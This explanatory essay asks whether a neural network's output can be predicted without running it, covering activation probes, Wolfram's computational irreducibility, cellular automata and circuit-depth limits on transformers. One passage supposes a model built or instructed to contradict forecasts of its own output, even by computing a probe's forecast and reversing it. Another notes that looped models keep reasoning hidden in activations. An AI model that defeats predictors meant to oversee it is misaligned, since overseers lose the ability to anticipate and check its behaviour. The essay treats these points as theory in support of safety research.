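# Whether a neural network's output can be predicted without running it

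## What it means to predict a network without running it

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone can find its output on a given input by carrying out that arithmetic, but for a large language model this takes trillions of operations per answer. A method that predicted the output with less computation would be useful to the operator of a language model, who would like to know whether a long answer will be wrong before generating it. Such a method could also help with safety. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) want to estimate the probability of catastrophic outputs so rare that trial runs may never produce one.

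A shortcut is a way to get a computation's result with substantially less work than carrying it out. A surrogate is any procedure that predicts a network's output, exactly or approximately, with less work than running the network. People disagree about what shortcuts and surrogates can do, partly because "predict" and "less work" each have several meanings.

### What a network computes

The building block, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, is a small unit that takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and produces a single number. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same from one run to the next. Units sit in layers, and each layer works on the numbers that the layer before it produced. For the simplest layered design, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, Wu and colleagues write the whole computation as one nested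 formula:

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi_L\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi_2(W^{(2)}\,\phi_1(W^{(1)}x))\cdots\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, each $W$ is a table of weights, $L$ is the number of hidden layers (those between input and output), and each $\phi$ is a simple function applied to every number separately. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers.

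A small network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows why it is difficult to predict an output without running the network. On the input (1, 2), a hidden unit with weights (1, −1) computes 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The other hidden unit, with weights (0.5, 1), computes 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the output unit has weights (3, 2), the network's output is 3 × 0 + 2 × 2.5 = 5. Without ReLU, the output would be $3(x_1 - x_2) + 2(0.5x_1 + x_2)$, which simplifies to $4x_1 - x_2$ and needs two multiplications instead of six. A hundred-layer network without ReLU would simplify in the same way. With ReLU, the simplified formula fails (it gives 2 on this input instead of 5) because which terms drop out depends on the input.

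Large language models are networks of this general kind with extra machinery. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (weights and a smaller number of added constants). Most large language models use the transformer design, in which an operation called attention lets the computation at one position in a text draw on earlier positions. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

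A naive implementation of this would reprocess the entire text for every new token. Practical systems instead store some activations of earlier tokens in a KV cache, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. Outside attention, the work of generating $n$ tokens then grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$. The cache is a modest shortcut that leaves the output unchanged, but the system must still generate tokens in order, because each step needs the token that the previous step produced. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore takes about 2,000 forward passes, one after another. The system can process a prompt in a single pass because it has all the prompt's tokens from the start.

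### Exact outputs, properties and averages

The most demanding task is to predict the exact output on one input. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2021) defines an ideal surrogate as one that returns the same output as the original program on every input. For a language model, the definition must also specify how tokens are chosen, because the weights and the prompt determine the text only if the random draws are fixed or the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the text is hard to predict exactly, because one wrong token changes the input to every later forward pass.

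Often only a property of the text matters, such as whether the answer is right, whether the model refuses the request, or how long the answer is. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried to predict whether a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, would write code that passes the tests for each of 444 programming tasks. The code could be up to 1,024 tokens long, but the prediction for each task was a single yes or no. A predictor may get that right without being able to predict the code itself, for instance by detecting signs that the task is hard.

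An average over many inputs is different again. Wu and colleagues take a network with particular weights and ask for its mean output, $\mathbb{E}[M_\theta(X)]$, when the inputs $X$ follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The usual way to find it is input sampling, also known as Monte Carlo: run the network on many random inputs and average the results. Reaching a typical error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, so an error of 0.01, on a scale where single outputs vary by about 1, takes some 10,000 of them. (Input sampling has nothing to do with the random drawing of tokens during generation, although people call both "sampling".)

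Success at one of these prediction tasks may help little with another. In Di Cicco's data, the model solved 178 of the 444 tasks on its first attempt, or 40.1 percent. Someone who knew only that average could not say which tasks the model would solve. Even an error-free prediction of which tasks it would solve would not provide any of the code it would write.

To save compute, a prediction of the exact output or a property of it on one input must also take less compute than one run of the network. Estimating an average by running the network takes thousands of runs, so a calculation may use far more compute than one forward pass and still be more efficient. The more accurate estimates of Wu and colleagues do use far more, at least as much as a number of forward passes proportional to the network's width (the number of units in a layer).

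### What "cheaper" means

The simplest measure of computation is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplications or additions. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives the standard rule of thumb that a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, one to multiply by the weight and one to add the product to a running total.

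Consider a model with 7 billion parameters, a prompt of 200 tokens and a response of 2,000 tokens, most of it chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token takes about 2 × 7 billion = $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs, so processing the prompt takes about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ and generating the response about $2.8 \times 10^{13}$. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, forecasts from the end of the prompt whether the answer will be right. The probe itself adds a negligible amount of computation, about 5,000 FLOPs for a weighted sum of the 2,560 activations that Di Cicco used. If the forecast makes the response unnecessary, skipping the response saves ten elevenths of the total computation. The remaining eleventh is a forward pass of the full network over the prompt, so the forecast still requires running the network,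 though not generating the answer.

The rule of thumb leaves out most of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on language models that interpret heart recordings, gives formulas that can be used to estimate the omitted work. If the 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, attention adds about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, or 4 to 5 percent, to generating the response, which barely changes the share of computation saved. For a response of 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs for attention, nearly twice the $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ that the rule gives for the whole response. The rule therefore understates how much computation a forecast could save when the reasoning is very long.

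Waiting time depends less on the amount of arithmetic than on sequential depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that each need the previous step's result. In a model of 36 layers, reading 200 tokens and writing 200 tokens take roughly the same number of FLOPs, but reading them takes a chain of 36 layers, while writing them takes a chain of about 7,200. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the theoretical minimum for a 13-billion-parameter model, serving one request on eight of Google's TPU chips, at about 5 milliseconds per generated token. At that rate, writing 2,000 tokens takes ten seconds, while reading a 200-token prompt takes a single step of roughly 5 milliseconds. The probe that avoids ten elevenths of the arithmetic would therefore eliminate nearly all of the wait.

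Spreading a forward pass over more chips produces tokens sooner but at a higher price per token, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies communication delays between chips as the limit on this speedup. A surrogate could also use more FLOPs than the network but fewer sequential steps, by doing its arithmetic in parallel.

Some predictors take little compute per query but a lot to prepare. Renda and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a conventional program that simulates computer processors. The network handled 2,820 pieces of code per second, compared with the simulator's 1,742, and its results differed from the simulator's by 9.1 percent on average, but training it took 500 passes over the data. The probe also takes compute to prepare. To train it on 1,000 prompts, the model must first answer all 1,000 in full, which takes about $3.1 \times 10^{16}$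 FLOPs, not counting the grading of the answers. Each response that the probe later makes unnecessary saves $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs, so it takes about 1,100 of them to make up for the compute used in preparation. The probe saves nothing when it predicts a good response and the operator goes on to generate it.

### What a fair test needs

Di Cicco's model failed 266 of its 444 tasks, so a predictor that always answered "fail" would be correct on about 60 percent of them but useless. Researchers therefore usually score yes-or-no predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a machine learning teaching page, defines this as the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Di Cicco's probe, which used the activations at the last token of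 the prompt, scored 0.881. Given one task that the model will solve and one that it will fail, the probe ranks them correctly about 88 percent of the time. Its accuracy on individual tasks can differ from this figure because it also depends on the threshold chosen for a yes or no.

The probe's score of 0.881 means little until it is compared with an input-only baseline, which predicts from the prompt alone. Di Cicco used prompt length as the baseline, which scored 0.657, and showed that the probe still reached 0.842 after subtracting the linear effect of length from every activation. Length alone therefore does not explain the probe's score. But length is a weak baseline, because a programmer who reads a task can guess whether it is hard, and a text classifier trained on the same 444 prompts might learn to do so too. With the weights fixed, the prompt determines every activation at its last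 token, so the activations cannot contain information that the prompt lacks. They can only make that information easier to extract, and a comparison with prompt length does not show how much easier.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the apparent advantage of using activations can depend on the baseline. It studies a looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers several times. A probe on the activations up to the 48th token of the response predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The test used 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the gap of 0.243 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.365. A stronger predictor that also used only the visible text did about as well as the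 activations across different questions. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty cannot help.

The test must also use held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in training the predictor or in the designer's choices about it. In each of 50 random splits of the data, Di Cicco chose among activations from eight layers using only the training tasks, since picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result. But the held-out tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so it is unknown how the probe would do on another kind of programming problem. All the results also concern one model.

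Finally, the comparison should count all the compute that each side uses. For a surrogate, this includes producing the labelled examples, training, and any partial run of the network that each query needs. The network should be run efficiently, with a KV cache, because beating the naive procedure is too easy. When the target is an average, AUROC does not apply, and Wu and colleagues instead compare the error that each method reaches for a given number of FLOPs.

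### Four views

One view applies the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility to neural networks. According to this idea, no method can find the state of certain processes after $n$ steps substantially faster than simulating all $n$. A view from complexity theory is that sequential depth sets the limit, because a long chain of dependent steps is hard to predict however much arithmetic one can do in parallel. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, including Wu and colleagues, work on mechanistic estimation because they think one can calculate a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs through it. Those who build probes, summaries and smaller stand-in models hold that a learned predictor can be good enough for the properties people care about, even if it never reproduces the exact output.

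## The view that some computations have no shortcut

In a short 1985 paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram treated physical processes as computations and asked how hard it is to work out their results. Physicists usually hope for a formula that skips the intermediate steps, such as one that gives a planet's position at any date without tracing its orbit. Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such formula, so the only way to learn what they will do is to follow them step by step. He developed the idea at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). His clearest examples are much simpler than any neural network.

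### Rule 90 and Rule 30

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update at once at each step. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, from 111 down to 000, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. A rule's number is its eight outcomes read in that order as a binary number.

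Rule 90 sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. From a single 1 it produces the rows 101, 10001, 1010101 and so on. This is the same as adding the two neighbours and recording only whether the sum is odd. If one traces the additions back to the start, a cell is 1 when an odd number of paths lead to it from the original 1, where a path moves one cell left or right at each step. A path that ends $x$ cells to the right after $t$ steps must have made $(t+x)/2$ moves to the right, so the number of paths is a binomial coefficient:

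$$a(t,x) = \binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

The cell is 0 if $t+x$ is odd or $|x| > t$. At step $t = 6$ and offset $x = 2$, the coefficient is $\binom{6}{4} = 15$, which is odd, so the cell is 1.

The coefficient does not have to be calculated, because by a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, $\binom{n}{k}$ is odd exactly when $n$ has a 1 in every binary place where $k$ has one. In binary, 6 is 110 and 4 is 100, so 6 has a 1 in the only place where 4 does, and the cell is 1. At offset 0, $k$ is 3, or 011 in binary. Its last digit is 1 and the last digit of 6 is 0, so that cell is 0. For a cell at step one million, the test compares two numbers of at most 20 binary digits, while filling in the pattern row by row would take about $10^{12}$ cell updates.

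Rule 30 is almost as simple to state. A cell takes its left neighbour's old value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour was 1. From a single 1 it produces 111, 11001, 1101111, and then an irregular pattern for which nobody has found a comparable formula. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, compare the time needed to simulate an automaton up to row $n$ with the time needed to compute row $n$ directly. Simulation time grows as $n^2$ for both rules. The time to compute row $n$ directly grows only as $n$ for Rule 90, but they know of no direct method for Rule 30.

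Rule 90 has a shortcut because it only adds, so the contribution of each 1 in the starting row can be worked out separately and combined with the others at the end. The "or" in Rule 30 prevents this, much as ReLU prevented the small network described earlier from simplifying to $4x_1 - x_2$. But a rule that lacks this shortcut may have another. Rule 254 sets a cell to 1 if it or either neighbour was 1, which is not addition of this kind either, yet from a single 1 its $n$th row is $2n+1$ consecutive ones.

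### Why Wolfram expects most systems to resemble Rule 30

According to *Computational Irreducibility*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, Wolfram argues that a system has a shortcut if its behaviour is obviously simple, meaning repetitive or nested like Rule 90's. He argues that in practically all other cases that arise naturally or from simple rules, predicting the outcome takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself does. Performing those steps on a faster computer does not count as a shortcut.

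His reason is his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. A predictor, whether a person, a formula or an AI, also has to compute its prediction. If the system is already as sophisticated as any computation can be, the predictor cannot be more sophisticated, and so it cannot skip steps. The best support for the principle is that very simple rules can be universal, or able to carry out any computation given a suitable starting state. Matthew Cook proved this for Rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules.

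The argument does not show that equally sophisticated systems are equally fast. Two universal computers can compute the same things in very different numbers of steps, and a good program can run faster than a bad one on the same computer. Equivalence alone therefore does not rule out a faster program for a particular system. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, observe that Wolfram does not seem to settle whether shortcuts do not exist or are merely unknown. They think his principle can be read in the second, weaker way.

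They also tried to find out how often shortcuts turn up. They tested Turing machines, the idealised computers in which theorists count steps, with only three internal states and two symbols. They ran each machine on 21 inputs and used a program that looks for formulas behind number sequences to predict the results of unfinished runs. In the final round, the program failed on 8 of 1,684 machines, or 0.47 percent. All eight had outputs that grew extremely fast, and the longest run took 894,481,409 steps. These results give little support to the idea that shortcuts are rare, although machines this small may mostly be too simple to test it. The eight failures do not prove that those machines have no shortcut, because they show only that one program did not find a formula.

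One machine in the experiment produced alternating ones and zeros, an easy pattern to see. The program required decimal numbers, so the outputs became 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42, 85, for which it found the formula $(2^{n+2} - 3 - (-1)^n)/6$. The way a system's outputs are written can make the system look harder to predict than it is.

The thesis concerns a system's complete behaviour, and Wolfram accepts that parts of that behaviour may be easy to predict. MathWorld quotes his examples: in Rule 30, any cell outside a central triangle is certain to be 0, and in Rule 110, one can skip ahead a limited number of steps wherever there are only a few well-separated structures. Some automata that seem to have no shortcut also become predictable under coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single cells.

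### A formal definition without a proven example

Wolfram originally said that one cannot reach step $n$ without going through the steps before it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a program could run Rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped and change them back at the end. It would not pass through the automaton's own rows, but it would not be a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore wrote a definition that allows for such re-encodings, and Zwirn revised it in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) after the mathematician Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample.

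The definition applies to any function $f$ that turns one whole number into another. For an automaton, $f(n)$ encodes row $n$. An enumerating machine is a Turing machine that, given $n$, computes $f(1), f(2), \ldots, f(n)$ in order and writes each one down. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes down other values, $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n$, from which a fixed second machine $P$ can quickly recover $f(1), f(2), \ldots, f(n)$. In the revised version, "quickly" means in a number of steps

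$$F(n) = O\big(T^*(n)/n\big)$$

where $T^*(n)$ is the time that the fastest possible program takes to compute $f(n)$, and the $O$ means "at most a constant multiple of". So $P$ may spend no more on one value than the average cost of advancing by one value. For an automaton that takes about $n^2$ steps, this allows about $n$ steps, just enough to write out a row of $2n+1$ cells. The 2011 version required $F(n)$ to be negligible compared with the average, which would have left $P$ too little time to write the row.

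A function $f$ is strongly computationally irreducible if every program that computes it works by running such an approximation and then applying $P$ to the last value. Any program that computes $f(n)$ must therefore first compute all the earlier values of $f$, or values that are easily converted into them.

Zwirn proves from this that no program can compute a strongly irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the function passes, by definition, through encoded versions of $f(1), f(2), \ldots$, so attaching $P$ to decode each value as it appears turns the program into an enumerating machine. The decoding takes at most about as long in total as the original program. If that program were much faster than the best enumerating machine, the new machine would also be faster than the best one, which is a contradiction.

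The theorem justifies Wolfram's intuition that a computation can't be done faster if its steps can't be skipped. But it applies only to functions that meet the definition of computational irreducibility, and nobody has proved that any function does. Zwirn and Delahaye listed Rules 30 and 110 as candidates, and Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still calls the existence of computationally irreducible functions an open problem.

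The 2011 list of candidates also included $2^n$ written in decimal, which does have a shortcut. Starting with 2 and squaring ten times gives $2^{1024}$ while skipping nearly all the powers in between. With fast multiplication, the total time grows only slightly faster than $n$, whereas writing out every earlier power takes time proportional to $n^2$. Zwirn pointed out in 2013 that $3^{2n}$ can be computed as $3^n \times 3^n$, and his later lists of candidates leave out $2^n$. A function that has a shortcut can easily seem irreducible when it is described step by step.

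Even if a function were proven irreducible, some of its values could still be easy to predict. Zwirn gives the example of a function whose odd-numbered values are those of a strongly irreducible function and whose even-numbered values are all 1. He still counts it as irreducible, in a weaker sense that requires the full computation only for infinitely many $n$. He also has to assume that a fastest program exists. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some artificial problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one.

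The definition concerns programs that work for every $n$, so it does not apply to a single result. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for one fixed answer just prints that answer. A neural network's output on a single prompt therefore cannot be irreducible in this sense. Applying the idea to a language model requires choosing a quantity that can grow, such as the number of tokens it generates.

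### Problems that provably resist speed-up

Computer scientists can prove that some problems have no substantial shortcut, though they cannot prove this for Rule 30. By the time hierarchy theorem, which they use in the proof, a large enough increase in computing time always makes more problems solvable. In the version Zwirn and Delahaye cite, any increase by more than a logarithmic factor is enough. For inputs of length $n$, for example, some problems can be solved in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$.

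In outline, the proof constructs a problem that no program can solve in fewer than $n^2$ steps. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to determine what that program outputs within $n^2$ steps when given its own text, and then to output the opposite. If a program solved this problem in fewer than $n^2$ steps, then when given its own text it would have to output the opposite of what it outputs, which is impossible. A slower program can solve the problem by simulating the input program step by step, with some extra time for bookkeeping.

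So for some problems, simulation is close to the best anyone can do. But this one is hard because its designer included an instruction to contradict every fast program. Rule 30 and the weather contain no such instruction, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether they are hard for some other reason. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a fast program that fails on some inputs might still give the right answer on most of the inputs anyone cares about.

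Zwirn and Delahaye show that no one can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about $\log^2 n$, since that would speed up every program it can run, including those for which the time hierarchy theorem rules out such a speed-up. Rule 110 is also universal, so a large enough speed-up that worked for all its starting rows would contradict the theorem too. (Predicting Rule 110 is also known to be P-complete, a result about sequential depth.) But translating a program into a starting row for Rule 110 increases the number of steps, so a moderate shortcut, say from $n^2$ steps to $n$, could exist without contradicting the theorem. The pattern from one particular starting row, such as a single 1, could also be easy to predict even if predicting the rule in general is hard.

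### What Wolfram thinks about neural networks

Wolfram has written about neural networks both as predictors and as systems to be predicted. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he tested a network as a predictor, training one with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of how a cellular automaton evolves. Given the first part of a pattern, the network continued the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and its small errors grew. He concludes that neural networks do "shallow computation", which exploits regularities and fails where a process requires a long irreducible calculation. He concedes that better networks might do much better in such experiments, and might even change his conclusions.

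Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training picks out computations that are themselves likely to be irreducible. This challenges the expectation that trained networks would be easy to predict because they compute only shallowly. His evidence comes from a simplified model of a network that he calls a rule array, a cellular automaton in which each cell follows one of two rules at each step. The choice of rules plays the part of the weights. To train the array, he changed one choice at a time at random and kept the change unless the result got worse.

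After 50,000 such changes, one array computed a simple function of one variable fairly closely. Other arrays learned to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. A person can do this by putting a single cell of the second rule in the right place, but training usually found an intricate arrangement with no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram infers that machine learning searches among complicated behaviours until it finds one that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism.

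He concludes that making a system predictable means making it computationally reducible, which gives up some of its power. A system that makes the fullest use of computation will be capable of behaviour that nobody can foresee without running it. He allows for one "loophole", which is that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", or aspects that take little work to predict. Large networks already show some regularity in the smooth curves that track their progress during training. He is unsure whether such regularities will help with the questions people care about.

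Wolfram's experiments show that training can produce intricate systems, but he expects, rather than proves, that these systems are irreducible. The trained array in his own example has learned a simple function, and anyone who knows that function can predict the array's output on the training inputs without running it. This shortcut is less reliable on other inputs. When Wolfram made small changes to a starting row, some of them changed the result, and he found no simple description of which ones did. The shortcut is also unavailable for a language model, because nobody can write the function it has learned as a short formula. Still, the example shows that a system's outputs may be easy to predict even when nobody can explain how it produces them.

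### Predicting a more capable system

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the limits of control over AI, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. He reasons that if a person could always predict the system's decisions, the person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. Similarly, a chess beginner who could always predict a grandmaster's next move could play those moves and would be as strong as the grandmaster.

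The argument works best for exact decisions across a wide range of situations, but it does not extend to every property of those decisions. A beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict, with great confidence, that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, an operator does not need to be able to write a model's answer to predict whether the model will refuse a request or how long its answer will be.

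What the predictor has access to also matters. Someone with a copy of the weights can predict a network exactly by running the copy, without being intelligent in any relevant sense. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that the person and the copy together are as capable as the original, but then the argument no longer limits how much computation a prediction takes. A program that made all the same decisions with less computation would be just as capable as the network, and would only show that the network had used more computation than necessary. The KV cache is one way to save computation like this, and comparing the intelligence of the predictor and the network doesn't show how much more could be saved.

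### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

People who argue that nobody can predict AI often cite two older theorems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. No general method can decide, for example, whether an arbitrary program will ever print a certain sentence. Both theorems rule out a method that works for every program, so they do not show that nobody can decide whether a particular AI will ever produce a harmful output.

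But both theorems concern all possible programs and depend on programs that may run forever. A forward pass always ends because it has a fixed number of layers, and a response also ends if the software limits its length. If the random draws are fixed, one can answer any question about the network's output on a given prompt by running it.

Questions about all prompts are also decidable if the prompts have a maximum length, since there are only finitely many of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ prompts of 200 tokens, too many to check one by one. But the halting problem and Rice's theorem do not address how much computation a decidable question requires. The time hierarchy theorem is more relevant because it concerns how many steps a bounded computation needs, although it does not show whether any given network is a hard case.

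The older theorems become more relevant if a language model can generate text without limit and use unlimited external storage, because a simple controller with unlimited memory can run any program. No single method could then decide for every such system whether it will stop. Particular cases may still be easy to decide, such as a program that prints one word and exits. Any real system also has limited time and memory, which makes the question decidable again, although answering it may take a lot of computation.

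### Forecasts that the system can read

The construction behind the time hierarchy theorem suggests another argument against prediction. Suppose that a predictor announces whether a system will answer yes or no, and that the system reads the announcement and does the opposite. In symbols, if the predictor's forecast for system $S$ on input $x$ is $Q(S,x)$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the system outputs

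$$S(x) = 1 - Q(S,x)$$

A language model instructed to contradict any forecast in its prompt could make every such forecast of its output wrong. More computing power or a better predictor would not help, because whichever answer is forecast becomes false once the model is given it.

The self-reference argument limits what a predictor can truthfully announce to a system built to contradict it. It does not show that the system's behaviour is unpredictable, because an observer who knows which forecast the system has read can privately predict its response. If the system reads "yes", the observer can predict that it will answer "no".

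A system could still contradict a private forecast if it could compute the forecast itself. For any probe that needs as little computation as the one described earlier, one could in principle design a large network that contains a copy of the probe, computes its forecast and then does the opposite. A predictor that needs a lot of computation is safer, since the network may not have enough compute to reproduce it.

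To build a network that contradicts a probe, the designer has to know the probe first. In practice, though, developers usually train the network first, and researchers then fit a probe to its fixed weights. Every predictor that uses little compute fails on some network, but it does not follow that all such predictors fail on the same one. Once the weights are fixed, a second probe may easily predict a network built to contradict the first, for example by computing the first probe's forecast and reversing it.

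## The view that the limit depends on sequential depth

Zwirn's definition of irreducibility counts the steps of a machine that does one thing at a time. The chips that run neural networks do thousands of things at once, so complexity theorists who study these networks pay more attention to sequential depth. A million processors can finish a million independent steps in the time one step takes. If each step needs the previous result, the extra processors don't help unless someone finds a way to rearrange the chain into a shorter one. On this view, an output is hard to predict when it depends on a long chain that nobody can shorten. The number of FLOPs matters less, because more processors can share the work.

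### Circuits, TC and P

Theorists measure such chains with circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each turning some 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The number of gates gives the total work. The depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, gives the elapsed time on unlimited hardware. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits suit transformers because a transformer is also a fixed stack of parallel stages.

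Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve, with majority gates allowed, at a depth that doesn't grow with $n$. TC lets the depth grow, but no faster than a fixed power of $\log n$. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in at most a fixed power of $n$ steps, with no separate limit on depth. TC0 lies inside TC, and TC lies inside P.

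Suppose someone applies $n$ known shuffles to five cards, and the problem is to determine whether the top card ends up at the bottom. Following the card takes $n$ steps, each of which depends on the one before. But the problem doesn't require that many sequential steps, because two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, so many processors can combine them in pairs. 1,024 shuffles become 512, then 256, and after ten rounds a single one. The depth grows like $\log n$, which puts the problem in TC. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical version of this example in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* and expect that no circuit of constant depth can solve it.

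Most theorists believe that some problems in P lie outside TC, and Liu and colleagues call those problems inherently serial. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, or even that TC0 is smaller than P.

The P-complete problems are the best candidates for problems in P that no low-depth method can solve. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it in a way that is easy to parallelise. A low-depth method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a low-depth method for all of P, and TC would equal P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given the circuit and its input.

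Another example is predicting whether a certain cell in Rule 110 is 1 after $n$ steps, given the starting row. Liu and colleagues infer that this problem is inherently serial from the fact that Rule 110 is universal. Universality alone is not enough, because the translation into Rule 110 in Cook's original proof could lengthen a computation exponentially. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that the problem is P-complete by finding a translation that adds only polynomially many steps.

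Liu and colleagues also say that one must simulate each step of Rule 110 in sequence, which is more than P-completeness shows. A cell's value ten steps from now depends on the 21 cells within a distance of ten, which can hold $2^{21}$ (about two million) patterns. If the outcome for each pattern is stored in a table, one round of lookups can advance the whole row ten steps. If TC and P differ, nobody can reduce $n$ steps to a power of $\log n$, but P-completeness does not rule out a tenfold reduction, or even a reduction to $\sqrt{n}$.

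### Why a single forward pass is shallow

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that, in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the numbers inside the network have about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens, enough to identify any position in the input.

In each layer, every position takes a weighted sum of information from other positions and then applies a small function to the result. The small function needs only constant depth, because a lookup table can replace it. For $n = 1{,}024$ tokens and 10-bit numbers, a table for a function of two numbers has $2^{20} = n^2$ rows, and a circuit can check all the rows at once. The sum also needs only constant depth, because majority gates can count. One set of gates tests in parallel whether at least one input is 1, at least two are, and so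 on up to $n$, and a few more gates turn the results into a binary number. A network with a fixed number of these layers therefore has constant depth.

Therefore, unless TC0 equals P, no such transformer can solve every case of a P-complete problem in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving linear equations exactly and deciding whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. They speculate that there is a "parallelism tradeoff". Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the computation is easy to parallelise, but any design that is equally easy to parallelise may have the same limitation.

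The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit. It does not give a length at which a particular model must fail, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a real transformer may solve such problems easily when $n$ is small. It also does not establish how many FLOPs a forward pass needs. A forward pass already takes very few sequential steps, so the theorem gives no reason to think its output is hard to predict.

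### How chain of thought adds depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. When a model with 80 layers generates 10,000 tokens, each token must pass through all 80 layers before the next can start, so the computation can contain a chain of up to 800,000 layer steps, each dependent on the one before.

This figure is an upper limit, since a model may write thousands of tokens that contribute nothing to its answer. A transformer's upper layers can influence its lower layers only through the token they select, so any dependent chain longer than 80 layers must pass through the written text.

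The extra depth greatly increases what a transformer can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any circuit of $T(n)$ gates by writing $T(n)$ tokens. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate, and later passes retrieve it through attention. The gain depends on the number of tokens. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), writing on the order of $\log n$ tokens adds little, while writing a number proportional to $n$ is enough for some tasks that involve tracking a state through the whole input. If the number of tokens may grow like any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, a result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) attributes to Merrill and Sabharwal.

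These theorems all show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, as the 2023 paper points out. Models can also add depth without generating text. Looped models, which reuse the same layers several times, can do whatever deterministic computation a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations, according to earlier work that *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews. Their intermediate results stay in the activations, where nobody can read them as text.

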